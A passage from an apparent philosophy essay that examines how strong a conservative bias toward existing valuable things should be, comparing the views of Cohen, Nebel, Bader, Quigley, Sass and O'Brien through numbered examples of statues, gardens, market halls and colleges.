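The conservative is still vulnerable to threats. Someone who threatens to replace a statue worth 10 with one worth 12 could demand up to 1 unit for leaving it alone, then repeat the threat the next week. Anyone who cares about anything can be threatened, but the conservative, unlike most victims, pays to prevent a gain in value.

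With bad things, a symmetrical bias can lead to a series of changes for the worse. Suppose existing bad things have a premium of 3 against them. An ugly building worth −10 then counts as −13, so the town should replace it with one worth −12. Once built, that one counts as −15, so a building worth −14 looks like an improvement. After ten such swaps the town has a building worth −30, having approved of every step, which is the slide Bader warns about. A multiplier of 1.2 reverses the sculptor's series. Ten successive replacements, each 10 per cent worse than the last, all count as progress and take the town from −10 to about −25.9, although it would refuse to make that change in one step.

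A symmetrical bias also allows a money pump. The town replaces the building worth −10 with the one worth −12, which then counts as −15, so going back to a building worth −10 also counts as an improvement. A developer could charge a small fee each way for as long as the town could pay. This cycle also breaks Masatlioglu and Ok's axiom. The conservative can avoid it by having no bias for or against bad things, but must then answer Bader's question about why only good things get a premium. Cohen's argument from cherishing provides part of an answer, since nobody has a corresponding reason to want a bad thing replaced by something worse.

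### Preferences that depend on the starting point

A preference that reverses whenever its object changes hands may look irrational even if it can't be exploited. Nebel defends it with a model from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which preferences depend on a reference point. A person might prefer x to y when x is the reference point (x ≻x y) and y to x when y is (y ≻y x). Holding both preferences at the same time would be irrational, but in this model a person's preferences are consistent at any given time. Tversky and Kahneman offered the model as a description of how people choose, and Nebel asks whether people can be right to choose that way.

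One worry is that this would excuse sour grapes, where we talk ourselves into preferring whatever we ended up with. The philosopher Dale Dorsey describes Erin, who fails as a dancer, becomes a painter and alters her preferences to avoid frustration. Dorsey denies that her new preference makes painting the better life for her, on the principle that whether one thing is better for someone than another doesn't depend on which is more likely to happen. Nebel replies that this principle would also rule out good reasons to keep what we have, such as the cost of converting the United States to the metric system. He thinks that if Erin learned she could still succeed as a dancer, she would have some reason to remain a painter, though perhaps a very weak one, because she might lose her conception of herself as a painter if she switched. He also denies that the model excuses people who come to prefer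 their own subjugation, since the nature of domination gives them reasons not to want it.

A deeper worry concerns transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Philosophers such as John Broome regard this as part of what "better than" means, as it is part of what "taller than" means. The cycle among x, y and z violates transitivity if all three preferences are meant to follow a single ranking of what is better. Nebel's indices avoid this because the preference for y over z is relative to a different starting point from the other two. But the conservative must then explain why a change of starting point should alter what we have reason to prefer.

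For an explanation, Nebel turns to Larry Temkin, who doubts that "better than" is transitive. Temkin compares very long lives. One with two years of excruciating torture seems better than one with four years of slightly milder torture, which seems better than one with eight years of torture milder still. If the series continues long enough, it reaches a life whose only extra burden is one more mosquito bite a month. If "better than" were transitive, that life would be the worst, but it seems far better than the first. Temkin concludes that how good an outcome is may depend on what we compare it with. Nebel suggests that, if so, we could guide our choices by comparing every option with the status quo. For instance, a committee filling a vacant post could choose the applicant who most improves on leaving it vacant, even if another applicant would seem better in a direct comparison.

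Nebel isn't certain how to respond to Temkin's arguments, and doesn't claim that using the status quo as a baseline solves the problems they raise. Even if it does, it supplies no conservative premium. Measured from x, statue y is better by 2 and z by 3.5. Under a rule of choosing the greatest improvement on what we have, we would choose z, but we would also replace x with a statue worth 10.1 if that were the only one on offer. Temkin's arguments might therefore justify giving the starting point a special role without justifying any reluctance to leave it.

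We can also describe the options more finely. "Having y after destroying x" and "having had y all along" are different histories, so someone can consistently prefer the second to keeping x, and keeping x to the first. *a confusion about preference orderings*, an online discussion of money pumps, goes further and suggests that an agent who pays to go round from A to B to C forever may like that history of the world, and so have no cyclic preferences. Finer descriptions suit Cohen, who objected to the destruction of x and not to y. But if any difference between histories can justify a difference in preference, no pattern of choice is inconsistent. Nebel makes this objection to a similar proposal by Frederic Schick, which he thinks would let preferences depend on almost any difference in how a choice is described. He compares his objection to Broome's point that we need substantive judgments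 about what matters before we can say which options count as different. The conservative can't get those judgments from consistency alone.

### When every step passes

Suppose the sculptor's stages are larger, and each improves the statue by 25 per cent. With a multiplier of 1.2, the owner should accept every one. After ten stages the statue is worth about 93 and nothing of the original remains. The rule would also have allowed the owner to make the whole change in a single step. When a single object changes at each stage, dividing the change into steps makes replacement harder to justify, because ten steps that each pass must together multiply the value by more than about 6.2, while a single step has to multiply it by only a little more than 1.2.

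The result can differ for things with many parts, because the parts can be replaced one at a time. In Chappell's notes, a workshop participant observes that we could harmlessly replace one rosebush in a garden with another of comparable beauty, but that changing the entire garden seems a greater loss. Suppose a garden has a hundred bushes, each worth 1, and the garden has a premium of 20 while the individual bushes have none. Replacing one bush with another worth 1.1 preserves the garden and adds a little value, so the gardener should do it. After a hundred such swaps, the garden is worth 110 and every original bush is gone. The rule would have ruled out making the same change all at once, because the threshold for replacing the garden was 120. A college could disappear in the same way through a century of acceptable reforms, or humanity through gradual replacement.

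The gardener could close the gap by requiring each new bush to make up for its share of the garden's premium, 0.2 per bush. A new bush worth 1.1 then falls short of the 1.2 required. But this rule forbids ordinary gardening and gives up the judgment that replacing one bush is harmless. Chappell reports that Cohen tried to explain that judgment away, and this example suggests why he might have wanted to. The participant preferred to accept the judgment and look for the limits of Cohen's thesis. The gardener could also add nothing to the requirement for the first few swaps, then add more as fewer of the original bushes remain. That seems closest to how people care about gardens, though someone would have to keep count over decades.

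### Judging whole plans, or remembering the original

One way to handle the sculptor's small steps is to judge the plan as a whole. The ten stages together take the statue from 10 to 25.9, far above the threshold of 12, so the owner should agree to all of them at the start. But the plan is hard to carry out. After the first stage, the owner has a statue worth 11 and is offered one worth 12.1, which the owner should refuse under the ordinary rule. An owner who foresees stopping there won't begin. *Money Pump with Foresight* describes how reasoning backwards from the last choice in this way can protect someone with cyclic preferences from the standard pump. In the sculptor's case, the same foresight prevents a gain. To complete the plan, the owner needs a binding contract or enough resolve to continue when the next stage fails the ordinary rule.

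Judging whole plans also means ignoring any reason to preserve the nine statues in between. That may be right if the sculptor made them only as stages. Nebel thinks we have no reason to preserve sandcastles and pavement drawings for as long as possible, and a half-finished recarving might be like them. But this would be a bad way to think about nine generations of people. Plans also often fail. If the money has a 10 per cent chance of running out at each stage, the full series has only about a 35 per cent chance of completion, and the owner may have destroyed the original for a statue worth 11. Without some allowance for this risk, anyone could persuade a conservative to accept a trivial improvement by calling it the first stage of a great one.

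The other repair is to anchor the premium to the original. In Bader's example, x keeps its premium of 3, but y gets none when it takes x's place. The owner who wrongly chose y can then correct the mistake by moving to z. The owner's attitudes before and after the swap also agree, since both count 13 lost and 12 gained. But anchoring doesn't solve the problem of the sculptor's small steps, because the owner still refuses the first one. It also gives no premium to anything that replaced something else. A cathedral that replaced an older church would have to give way to any slightly better cathedral.

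A more plausible version lets the replacement's premium grow over time. Nebel thinks that if All Souls had just changed beyond recognition, our loyalty would still lie with the old college, but he finds it implausible that we should stay loyal forever to what we first valued. Quigley similarly argues that conservative attitudes towards a destroyed thing fade gradually. Suppose y's premium rises steadily from 0 to 3 over thirty years. The threshold for replacing y starts at 12 and reaches 13.5 after fifteen years, so the owner should still correct the mistake by moving to z during those fifteen years, but should keep y after that. The owner's attitude to the original swap then changes slowly instead of overnight. However, Cohen's essay gives no basis for choosing thirty years, and any such delay looks wrong when the thing valued is a person, since a day-old baby is no more replaceable than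 a ten-year-old.

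## What each justification implies about the size of the bias

Whether a replacement's premium should appear overnight, grow over thirty years or never arrive depends on why existing things deserve one. Nebel distinguishes three answers. Under existential conservatism, Cohen's view, we have reason to preserve a thing because it exists and has final value. Under attitudinal conservatism, the reason is that we value the thing, and under object-affecting conservatism, it comes from what is good for the thing itself. Quigley adds a reason to want such a bias, which is that people who accept much of what they have lead more contented lives. Only Quigley puts figures on the bias, but each of these justifications would make it large in some cases and small or absent in others.

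Two examples show how the justifications differ. One is an old market hall that thousands of townspeople love, and the other is a beautiful planet so remote that nobody will ever know about it. Suppose the hall is worth 10 and the planet 1,000, before any premium, and that destroying either would make way for something 5 per cent better.

### Respect for existing things

On Cohen's view we have reason to keep both, because each exists and has final value. But his argument doesn't settle whether the reason to keep the planet is a hundred times as strong as the reason to keep the hall, or only equally strong. If the mistake is to treat a thing as a mere container for value, it is arguably the same mistake however valuable the thing is, which suggests a fixed margin. If the mistake is to respond inadequately to a thing's value, the margin should grow with that value, because more valuable things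 deserve a greater response.

His distinction between things and their value may even be compatible with a premium of zero. Quigley uses Samuel Scheffler's example of Jill, a painter who wants to paint new works. She doesn't care about maximising the amount of art in the world, nor especially about preserving it. Quigley adds that she might destroy one of her paintings to make another that she knows will be worth less. Jill doesn't care only about the quantity of value, yet she has no bias toward what already exists.

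Nebel offers several counterexamples to Cohen that also bear on the size of the bias. In one, you are enjoying a pleasant sensation and could have a slightly better one instead. You should choose the better one, even though the first exists and is good for its own sake. Nebel means purely sensory pleasures; we would not welcome trading our pleasure in our children's accomplishments for a greater pleasure in a meal. He concludes that existential conservatism covers too much. His example also helps with Bader's question about what kind of function the premium is. If a pleasure worth 10 has a premium of 0 and a painting worth 10 has a premium of 3, the premium cannot be a function of value alone, whether fixed, linear or curved.

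We have no reason to preserve a sandcastle or a chalk drawing for as long as possible. One explanation is that a sandcastle would lose some of its value if it were permanent. Nebel replies that we would then be letting the sandcastle be destroyed for the sake of its value, which is the attitude Cohen condemned. So the premium seems to depend partly on how long a thing of that kind ought to last.

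The premium may also depend on how closely the replacement resembles the original. An owner who exchanges one of Princess Diana's dresses for another may have little to regret, but may have more to regret if the replacement is a finer dress with no connection to Diana. Bader's Δ(x) leaves resemblance out because it doesn't mention y, the replacement. But if a close resemblance lowers the premium, the bias becomes weaker in Cohen's own example, where one fine statue replaces another. Scarcity may matter too. In the doctoral thesis *Preserving value in the face of climate change*, Westeren (2025) reports a suggestion by Gwen Bradford and others that our reason to preserve things of a distinctively valuable sort grows as fewer of them remain.

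In *Conservatism Reconsidered*, O'Brien (2021) argues that our judgments about Cohen's cases don't favour Cohen's thesis over standard theories of value, and proposes a purer test. As Quigley describes it, time is infinite in both directions. In one history, a valuable thing has always existed but ceases to exist at a certain moment. In the other, it begins to exist at that moment and lasts forever. The person choosing will live alongside it either way. The thing exists for just as long in both histories, so if you prefer the second, you seem to care about the destruction itself.

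Because everything else is equal, even a tiny premium would produce this preference. To measure the premium, we could make the thing in the second history gradually less valuable and ask when you would switch to the first. Quigley suspects that the preference is weak. Cohen thought that every sane person has some conservative bias, but Quigley isn't sure that seeing no difference between the histories would be a reason to doubt your sanity. If Quigley is right, existence alone supports little more than a tie-breaker, and most of the townspeople's reluctance to lose their hall comes from something else.

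### Attachment

Scheffler (2018), in *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, argues that some of our strongest reasons for caring about humanity's future come from our existing attachments and our disposition to preserve what we value, rather than from a duty to promote the good. As Nebel explains the view, valuing something involves attachment, attachment requires acquaintance, and nobody can be acquainted with something that doesn't yet exist. In Quigley's example, people who dislike opera can recognise that an opera house is valuable without feeling its closure as they would feel the loss of their favourite concert venue. So the townspeople can be attached to their market hall but not yet to its replacement, however good it would be.

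This explains why the bias favours existing things. It doesn't establish how strong the bias is, but the strength presumably depends on how many people are attached to a thing and how deeply. If the town's attachment adds 4 to the hall, the threshold is 14, and a replacement worth 10.5 falls well short. Nobody is attached to the planet, so it has no premium and should give way to the replacement worth 1,050. On this view a thing must be worth valuing to have a premium, but the premium doesn't grow with its value, so a second-rate hall with devoted users could have a larger premium than a masterpiece that nobody has seen.

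Westeren gives attachment a similar role in deciding what to save from climate change. In a house fire, you might rescue the family cat and your grandmother's necklace and let a more expensive television burn. You have an additional reason to save irreplaceable things, even if they aren't more valuable overall. Westeren denies that irreplaceable things always come first, because some of them matter little while some replaceable things matter immensely.

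Westeren also thinks policymakers have reason to protect objects and practices that have shaped the life of a whole community, but not a houseplant that is irreplaceable to its owner because it came from a close friend. Westeren sets no minimum number of people, but thinks we should regret a loss less when few people value the thing or when it closely resembles other things. By this standard, we should regret losing the market hall much more than losing the planet.

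If the strength of the bias depends on attachment, it can also depend on a mistake. Westeren grew fond of some tree stumps near Oxford, believing they were the remains of poplars that the poet Hopkins had mourned. They were from different trees, but Westeren thinks they still had a personal kind of value. That seems right for one person's attachment, but it is less clear that a town's attachment should count in full if it rests on a false story about who built the hall.

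Greaves, in *Scheffler, Samuel. Why Worry About Future Generations?*, raises a more general objection. She thinks that much of Scheffler's account describes how we do care about future generations, so it may only replace the question of why we should care about them with the question of why we should love humanity. A measure of attachment is open to the same objection, because a survey could establish how much the townspeople love their hall without establishing whether they love it too much.

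Meijers and Wolters (2020), in *Samuel Scheffler, Why Worry About Future Generations?*, accept that we have such reasons but doubt their strength. They point out that people in rich countries may have non-moral reasons to prevent global poverty, but that these are trivial beside the badness of poverty itself. They think Scheffler's reasons, as he presents them, are similarly "easily defeasible". By the same reasoning, the town's attachment might be reason enough to refuse a handsomer hall but not a clinic that the town badly needs. They also suggest how the reasons could carry more weight. If we need future generations to lead lives rich in value, and justice requires us to protect one another's capacity for such lives, then we may owe it to people alive now to care about those who come later. Their weight would then depend on what justice requires as well as on how strongly people feel.

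Nebel objects that attachment gives outsiders too weak a reason to protect what exists. Suppose a resident would lose 5 if the hall were replaced, but would eventually gain 5.1 from coming to love the new one. If outsiders should protect her attachment only to spare her harm, they have no reason to stop the replacement, because it leaves her slightly better off. Nebel thinks they should still prevent it if they easily can. If so, the premium must be larger than the net harm to the people who are attached. But his verdict is most convincing if nobody has asked the resident what she wants. If she has thought it over and prefers the new hall, it is hard to justify an outsider blocking it, so some of the verdict's appeal may come from her right to decide.

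### Contentment and the cost of letting go

Quigley agrees that conservatism grows out of attachment but thinks attachment needs a justification. Without one, we might do better to train ourselves out of it. His answer develops Cohen's idea of accepting the given. Someone who is always ready to exchange a spouse for a similar but better one will probably lead a less happy life, even if the exchanges succeed. We should try to improve some things, but we can't be content if every part of our lives is always open to replacement.

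Quigley suggests we could model the bias as a multiplier. A conservative might treat a familiar thing as 1.2 times as valuable as it is, while someone who treated it as 3 times as valuable would be an extreme and indefensible conservative. For the market hall, these multipliers give thresholds of 12 and 30. They are illustrations, and Quigley admits he has said little about how strong the bias should be. But he also concludes that "we should not pass up very large improvements", which counts against the higher multiplier, because it would lead the town to refuse a hall two and a half times as good as its current one.

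The multiplier fits awkwardly with some of Quigley's other claims. He extends the bias to things of no particular value, such as Cohen's favourite pencil eraser, which Cohen might reasonably keep over one with a slightly attractive illustration. He also thinks people can be attached to bad things, such as unjust laws, and that losing them is a real harm even when justice requires it. The table compares a multiplier of 1.2 with a premium of 2 for attachment.

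| Object of attachment | Its own value | Value × 1.2 | Value + 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unjust law | −10 | −12 | −8 |
| A pencil eraser | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| A statue | 10 | 12 | 12 |

The multiplier gives the eraser no protection, because 1.2 times zero is zero. It also makes the unjust law count as worse, so the people attached to it would have more reason than anyone else to want it repealed. Adding an amount instead gives the eraser a little protection and makes the law count as less bad, though still bad enough to repeal. Quigley's account therefore seems to require a premium that varies with people's attachment and not in proportion to the value of the thing, though he doesn't draw this conclusion.

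He also considers whether any multiplier can represent taking something as given, which seems to mean not comparing it with alternatives at all. The bias may instead determine when we start to deliberate. A town might reconsider its hall only when the hall causes 5 units of trouble a year, and a more conservative town only at 8. Only problems with the existing hall, such as a leaking roof, could then start the discussion. A contented town might never look at plans for a hall ten times as good, which is hard to reconcile with Quigley's view about very large improvements. The town would need a second trigger, such as learning of a large enough gain.

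His other suggestion avoids this difficulty. People have limited time, so they deliberate mostly about close calls, and the bias affects both which calls are close and how people decide them. If the hall counts as 12, a replacement valued at 10.5 isn't worth discussing, but one valued at 12.5 is. One valued at 100 is so much better that the town hardly needs to discuss it.

If contentment justifies the bias, we might expect a roughly fixed margin. Reopening a settled question could reduce someone's peace of mind by 2 units whether it concerned a mug or a great painting. But contentment requires only that we accept many things, not any particular one. Someone settled in her home, marriage and work could replace her furniture every year without becoming restless. Contentment also benefits the person who has it, so one householder's peace of mind couldn't justify refusing a clinic that would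 treat thousands.

Quigley points out that much of the value of accepting things comes from not making comparisons, so someone who applies any such margin, for example by multiplying by 1.2 before every decision, has already lost part of the benefit. An observer might be able to estimate how strong the bias should be, but the person who has it would usually do better not to calculate.

Quigley uses contentment to justify the general disposition. In a particular case, he weighs the pain of severed attachments against the benefits of the replacement, so he sees no ultimate conflict between conservatism and maximising value. This approach also answers the charge that any threshold is arbitrary, because the threshold is the point at which the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, including the pain. But the pain usually passes. Quigley describes grief, a period of transition and then an openness to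 something new, although that openness may never come after a traumatic loss.

This makes the result depend heavily on how long the replacement lasts. Suppose that demolishing the hall would cause 300 units of distress, and that the new hall would be better by 2 units a year. The new hall would take 150 years to make up for the distress. The town should therefore keep the old hall if the new one would stand for only a century, but replace it if the new one would stand for three. Later generations would enjoy the better building without having lost the old one. So even a small improvement can outweigh the distress of severed attachments, provided that it lasts long enough.

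None of this protects the remote planet, since nobody's contentment depends on it. Nebel thinks we have reason to preserve such planets even if more beautiful ones would take their place. Quigley replies that this isn't an everyday intuition, whereas Cohen wanted to explain a disposition nearly everyone has. He adds that many people happily eat factory-farmed pigs and cows, whose moral status is surely more secure than a planet's. That is weak evidence, because people often ignore reasons they have. He makes a better point when he says that a reason to protect distant things needn't be a conservative one. If creating a planet worth 1,000 is as important as preserving one, the existing planet's value still counts, but it gets no premium for already existing.

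### Restoring what has gone

Conservatives often want to bring back what they have lost as well as keep what they have, which provides another test of the bias's strength. Nebel imagines that All Souls accepts outside money, admits undergraduates, hosts kindergarten birthday parties and becomes a Christian rock record label. Just afterwards, Cohen has a chance to reverse the changes. He would surely take it, but existential conservatism gives him a reason to preserve the new All Souls and none to restore the old one. Nebel also imagines that Averroes forged the lost second book of Aristotle's *Poetics*. Nebel thinks we should destroy the forgery if that is the only way to recover the original.

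Quigley accepts the problem but not the examples. The remade college is plainly worse than the original, so we could want the old one back simply because it was better. A fair test needs a replacement that is at least as good. As Quigley notes, Cohen acknowledged that his view favours the new thing, saw this as a shortcoming and looked to personal value for a remedy.

Attachment can justify restoring what was replaced, and it also explains how the bias could fade. Suppose the town has just replaced its hall, worth 10, with one worth 10.5, and could restore the original. The old hall still has 4 units of attachment and the new one has none, so the old hall counts as 14 and the town should bring it back. If attachment to the old hall falls steadily to zero over twenty years, while attachment to the new one rises steadily from zero to 4 over the same period, their totals are equal after 8.75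 years. From then on the town should keep the new hall. The twenty years are invented, but in a real case the period would depend on how quickly people stop missing one building and grow fond of another.

Nebel sees a difficulty here. If people can remain attached to a hall that no longer exists, perhaps through their memories, they might also become attached to one they have only imagined. The bias would then no longer distinguish what has existed from what might exist. Quigley accepts this consequence. If someone has spent years designing a dream home, he thinks we should build them that house rather than a very different one that is slightly more valuable. Such cases are rare, because imagined things tend to keep changing in our minds and we seldom know them as well as real ones.

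This concession means the bias can disappear in some cases. If half the town loves the old hall and the other half has spent ten years on detailed plans for a new one, both buildings have a premium, and the two could cancel out. A conservative who thinks existence itself matters would reject this result. On Quigley's account, the old hall usually has the advantage only because more people know it well.

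### What the thing itself stands to lose

Nebel's own view gives existing things an advantage that doesn't depend on who knows them. He thinks people have status-value, meaning they are worth caring about for their own sakes and not merely as places where something good is found. Kantians express a similar idea when they say that people have dignity and not a price. Nebel rejects the idea that value is a quantity like mass, which can be found in different objects and added up. He is inclined to think that artworks, friendships and ecosystems have status-value too, but he doesn't insist on it.

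According to Nebel's object-affecting conservatism, we have reason to preserve a thing with status-value when, and because, preserving it is good for it. On this view, we have no matching reason to create a replacement. Many philosophers hold that coming into existence can't be better for someone than never existing, and Nebel extends the principle to everything that can fare well or badly, so a hall that is never built is no worse off for it. The ability to fare well or badly isn't enough to give us reason to preserve something, since things can go well for the Nazi Party, which isn't worth caring about for its own sake.

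Nebel doesn't measure how strong the reason to preserve a thing is, but his view suggests that its strength depends on how much the thing would lose. There should be a stronger reason to preserve a hall with three good centuries ahead of it than an equally beautiful one that is about to collapse. The reason would weaken as a thing approached its proper end, which comes soon for a sandcastle, a conversation or a song. There would be no such reason to preserve a pleasure, because it is good for the person who feels it and has no good of its own to protect. So the view gives plausible answers in the cases that are difficult for existential conservatism.

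The planet could now have the strongest claim, because replacing it might deprive it of billions of years. This assumes that the planet has status-value and that lasting longer is good for it. If only sentient beings have status-value, neither the planet nor the hall is protected in this way, although the townspeople's attachment would still count in the hall's favour.

Nebel's view also changes what it means for a replacement to be better. The new hall's extra value matters if the townspeople would enjoy it, since they already exist and have a good of their own. The new planet would benefit nobody. If there is no impersonal value, its greater beauty gives us no reason to create it, even if it were worth a million instead of 1,050. Nebel accepts that we can have reason to preserve a thing even when we ought not to preserve it, but here even a weak reason to preserve would be enough, because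 we would have no reason to create the replacement. The same reasoning could apply to people and AI successors. It relies on two disputed claims, that value is never impersonal and that existence can't benefit the one who comes to exist.

### A status instead of an amount

Bader prefers a deontic reading, on which irreplaceability is a status that we must respect. If he is right, existence adds no value to a thing, so we have to ask which reasons can justify destroying it rather than how much value its existence adds.

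We already think this way about persons. A surgeon may not let a patient die because another person would be happier or more talented in the patient's place, however large the difference. But the surgeon may treat five other patients first if there isn't time to treat all six. Saving more lives is a relevant reason, but the superiority of a substitute isn't, so the protection can be unlimited against one kind of gain and limited against another. A single threshold for "better" hides this difference because it treats beauty, happiness and lives saved as amounts of the same thing.

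If saving lives can justify demolishing the hall, we still need to know how many lives or how great a risk would be enough, and the answer may be vague. But a new hall's beauty would no longer help justify demolition unless beauty were the right kind of reason.

Status is harder to apply to artworks. If a garden ornament and a Tintoretto have the same status, they deserve the same respect, and it seems absurd that we could never justify melting down the ornament to make a finer statue, however much finer it was. If status comes in degrees, something must determine the degree. Nebel seems to allow for degrees when he suggests that Averroes's forgery may be less worth caring about for its own sake than Aristotle's original. But if more valuable works have a higher status, how strongly a work is protected again depends on its value, and we again face Bader's question about what form that dependence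 takes.

One response is to reserve this kind of status for persons and perhaps some animals. Westeren similarly holds that individual humans and at least some animals are irreplaceable for their own sakes, while most other irreplaceable value comes from a relation to people or communities. The hall would then have a limited premium that varied with the town's attachment to it, and the planet would have none. No multiplier could express the townspeople's protection, because no degree of improvement would by itself be a reason to replace them.

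## Judgments about cases as a measure of the bias

None of these justifications supplies a number for things like statues and colleges, so we might look for one in our judgments about cases. We could imagine a thing worth 10, offer people better and better replacements, and note when they stop refusing. If they refuse a replacement worth 12.9 and accept one worth 13.1, the threshold is about 13 and the premium about 3.

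But this assumes that the existing thing is worth 10. The threshold is x + Δ(x), and we can infer only the sum from the judgments. People who refuse every replacement worth less than 13 may value the existing thing at 10 and require a premium of 3, or they may value it at 13 and have no conservative bias.

### What an improved college might lack

In *Conservatism Reconsidered*, O'Brien argues that this problem affects Cohen's own cases. In All Souls Enhancement, changes would make the college more valuable overall, but the improved college may lack a kind of value that the old one had. Suppose the old college has scholarship worth 6 and old customs worth 4, while the new one would have scholarship worth 11 and no old customs. The total rises from 10 to 11, but the added scholarship is a different kind of value from the lost customs. Someone who cares only about value, but recognises more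 than one kind, therefore has a reason to be reluctant to make the change.

With these numbers, that person should still accept the change, so the lost customs explain reluctance but not refusal. A small adjustment would explain refusal too. If the customs are instead worth 5.5, the old college is worth 11.5, and keeping it maximises value. We can't rule this out, because nobody has a reliable way to measure the value of old customs.

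A conservative can reply that this explanation multiplies kinds of value. It needs one kind that the college has and its replacement lacks, another for the Tintoretto, and another for a statue replaced by a slightly better one in the same style. If the new statue lacks only being the old one, the extra kind of value is just Cohen's premium under another name. The reply works well for the two statues but less well for All Souls, because most people already think that tradition and scholarship are valuable in different ways. All Souls, the college Cohen cared about, is therefore a poor case for measuring the bias.

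### The demand for a test

Sass develops the objection with one source of value, historical significance. The pen Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation may be valuable for its own sake because of what he did with it. If history can add final value in this way, people who maximise value will often keep old things. The customs of All Souls may also be good for morale, which is another reason to think replacing them would lower the total value.

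People who maximise value have a principled test for when to replace something. Sass imagines a historic building that is a fire hazard and would be very expensive to repair. A maximiser would add the building's final value, which comes from its history, beauty and rarity, to its usefulness, and keep it only if the total exceeded that of a modern replacement. Conservatives agree that some buildings should go, so they need a test too. If they say we should keep whatever is historic or beautiful enough, they sound like their opponents. If they say it is just a fact that we should keep certain things, they have only restated what they were supposed to explain.

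Sass accepts that an artist may destroy one painting while making a better one, and that a country may replace a constitution that embodies its ideals when times change. Sass therefore defends a narrower thesis about things that put us in touch with a cultural and historical heritage, as *Guernica* does with Picasso's genius in a way that no reproduction can. For some of these things, Sass argues, historical significance is a sufficient reason to keep them even if a "somewhat more valuable" replacement is available, though "somewhat" is no more precise than Cohen's "within limits".

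Sass tests the thesis by stipulating the values of two buildings. Old Building is valuable for its history, beauty and cultural importance, and New Building would be valuable as convenient, productive office space. After counting every cost and benefit, they are worth exactly the same. People who maximise value should be indifferent, yet it seems fitting to regret destroying Old Building more than never building New Building. Sass argues that if we have a stronger reason to keep Old Building in this case, we might still have one if New Building were better by 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001 units.

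Smaller gaps make the judgment easier to accept but less informative about the size of the bias. Someone who would keep Old Building at a gap of 0.1 has a premium of at least 0.1, but it could be 600. To find the threshold, we would have to widen the gap to 1, then 5, then 50, until the judgment changed. Sass doesn't need the threshold, because one case where we should keep the less valuable thing is enough to refute the view that we should always maximise value.

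A consequentialist can answer that people may not believe the stipulation that Old Building is worth slightly less than its replacement. They may go on thinking of it as worth more, and so want to keep it. Sass takes this answer seriously because the consequentialist has a simple and plausible account of reasons, on which the weight of a reason always matches the amount of value at stake. The answer is especially plausible when the gap in value is tiny, because hardly anyone can imagine a historic building and an office block that differ in value by exactly 0.001 units.

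### When reasons outweigh the value they protect

Sass's main response is that our reason to preserve a thing may be stronger than our reason to create it. Let x be an existing thing and y its possible replacement, and suppose that our reasons have these weights:

| | Reason to create | Reason to preserve |
|---|---|---|
| x | 90 | 98 |
| y | 95 | 95 |

If neither existed, we should create y. But if x already exists, we should keep it, because 98 is more than 95. Sass uses the numbers only to illustrate the pattern, and the margins could be larger or smaller.

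Whether y is more valuable depends on how value relates to reasons. If a thing's value matches the strength of our reason to create it, y is better by 5. If its value matches the average strength of our reasons to create and to preserve it, x is worth 94 and y is better by 1. In both cases, we have a stronger reason to keep the less valuable thing. If value matched only the strength of our reason to preserve, x would be worth 98 and keeping it would maximise value. Sass finds this last assumption highly unintuitive.

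The same choice determines the size of the premium. If a replacement's value matches our reason to create it, as y's does, it should take x's place only if it is worth more than 98. The premium is then 8 if x is worth 90, 4 if x is worth 94 and zero if x is worth 98. Even if we knew the exact weight of every reason, we couldn't calculate the premium without deciding how value is related to those reasons.

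Sass supports the pattern with a pair of choices. In the first, a town could replace its cathedral with a theme park, which would help the economy and give children something to do besides playing video games. It seems right to keep the cathedral. In the second, the town has no cathedral and could build either a very similar one or the theme park. Permits and zoning rules would delay the park's opening until the new cathedral had become as historically significant as the one in the first choice. Here it may seem right to build the park.

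This pair is more useful for measurement than Old Building and New Building, because the choice of what to build provides a separate check on value. We could imagine better and better theme parks and look for the point at which the town should build the park instead of a new cathedral, and the point at which it should demolish an existing cathedral to make room for the park. If those points were 90 and 98, the premium would be 8. People who thought cathedrals were worth more than we had stipulated would presumably think so in both choices, so their error would cancel out.

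Still, the choices differ in more than whether the cathedral already exists. An existing cathedral has people who love it, while those deciding whether to build one may not live to see it become historic. Another of Sass's pairs has a similar problem. Tearing down a war memorial for a theme park seems grossly disrespectful to the dead, but a town without a memorial might reasonably build the park and settle for a much smaller memorial. That town would still honour its dead, whereas a town that tore down its only memorial might not.

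Consequentialists could accept these judgments and say that existence itself adds value. Sass finds this odd, partly because philosophers don't usually treat existence as a property. Past existence might add value instead, but it seems to add none to a cinema or a state of happiness. Consequentialists could also say that a heritage has value beyond that of the things that sustain it. Sass doubts that this would explain why preserving an existing heritage matters more than making new things that will become historic.

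Sass suggests two explanations that don't depend on amounts of value. The first relies on what the philosopher Stephen Darwall calls recognition respect, or giving something its due weight when we decide what to do. We may owe this respect to our heritage, and we show it by caring for the things that connect us with it, including memorials to the Holocaust and the Rwandan genocide. An unbuilt cathedral isn't yet part of a heritage, so declining to build it shows no disrespect. The second is that a connection with one's heritage is a virtue. Someone who took no interest in any museum, tradition or historic building would be missing part of a good life.

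These explanations could imply very different premiums for the same building. If demolishing an old church is disrespectful, it may be just as disrespectful in a city with two hundred others. But if the reason to preserve churches is to give people opportunities to connect with their heritage, losing one would matter little in that city and a great deal in a village with only one.

Sass also compares how much reason we have to regret different losses. Suppose a firm demolishes an office to build one with slightly more space and better lighting. We would worry about an executive who became very emotional over the old office, even if it had supported a huge amount of economic activity. But if a painter reworks a good painting into a great one, it would be nasty to reproach an art lover for crying over the first version. Regret is a poor gauge of the threshold, but if it is any guide to the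 premium, the office had a much smaller premium than the painting despite having far more value. This suggests, as does Nebel's example of the sensory pleasure, that the premium doesn't depend on value alone.

Sass offers no general test. A critical new hospital should usually take precedence over a historic building. A building that is merely 150 years old might have to make way for a hotel, but perhaps not if a treaty was signed there. Sass admits that such judgments may be inconsistent or false, but points out that consequentialists also rely on intuition when they assess how valuable something is. Perhaps these decisions ought to be hard, and local communities are often better placed than philosophers to make them. That seems right for a particular building, but a community still has to decide how much weight to give the past. Brighouse made the same complaint when Cohen declined to discuss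 proportions.

### Mirrored Histories

O'Brien's Mirrored Histories test uses two infinite histories. The same thing exists in both, so the test avoids comparing a thing with its replacement.

| | Before the moment | After the moment |
|---|---|---|
| History A | The thing has always existed | The thing no longer exists |
| History B | The thing does not yet exist | The thing exists forever |

A preference for History B therefore can't come from an extra kind of value, as reluctance in the All Souls case might. Historical significance can't explain it either, because the thing in History A is always infinitely old, so if age adds value, that counts in favour of A. Neither history is the status quo, so a preference for the status quo can't explain it. O'Brien concludes that, for people who share Cohen's attitude, the case supports Cohen's thesis over a wide range of non-conservative views.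 People without that attitude may have no preference, and the case gives them no reason to acquire one.

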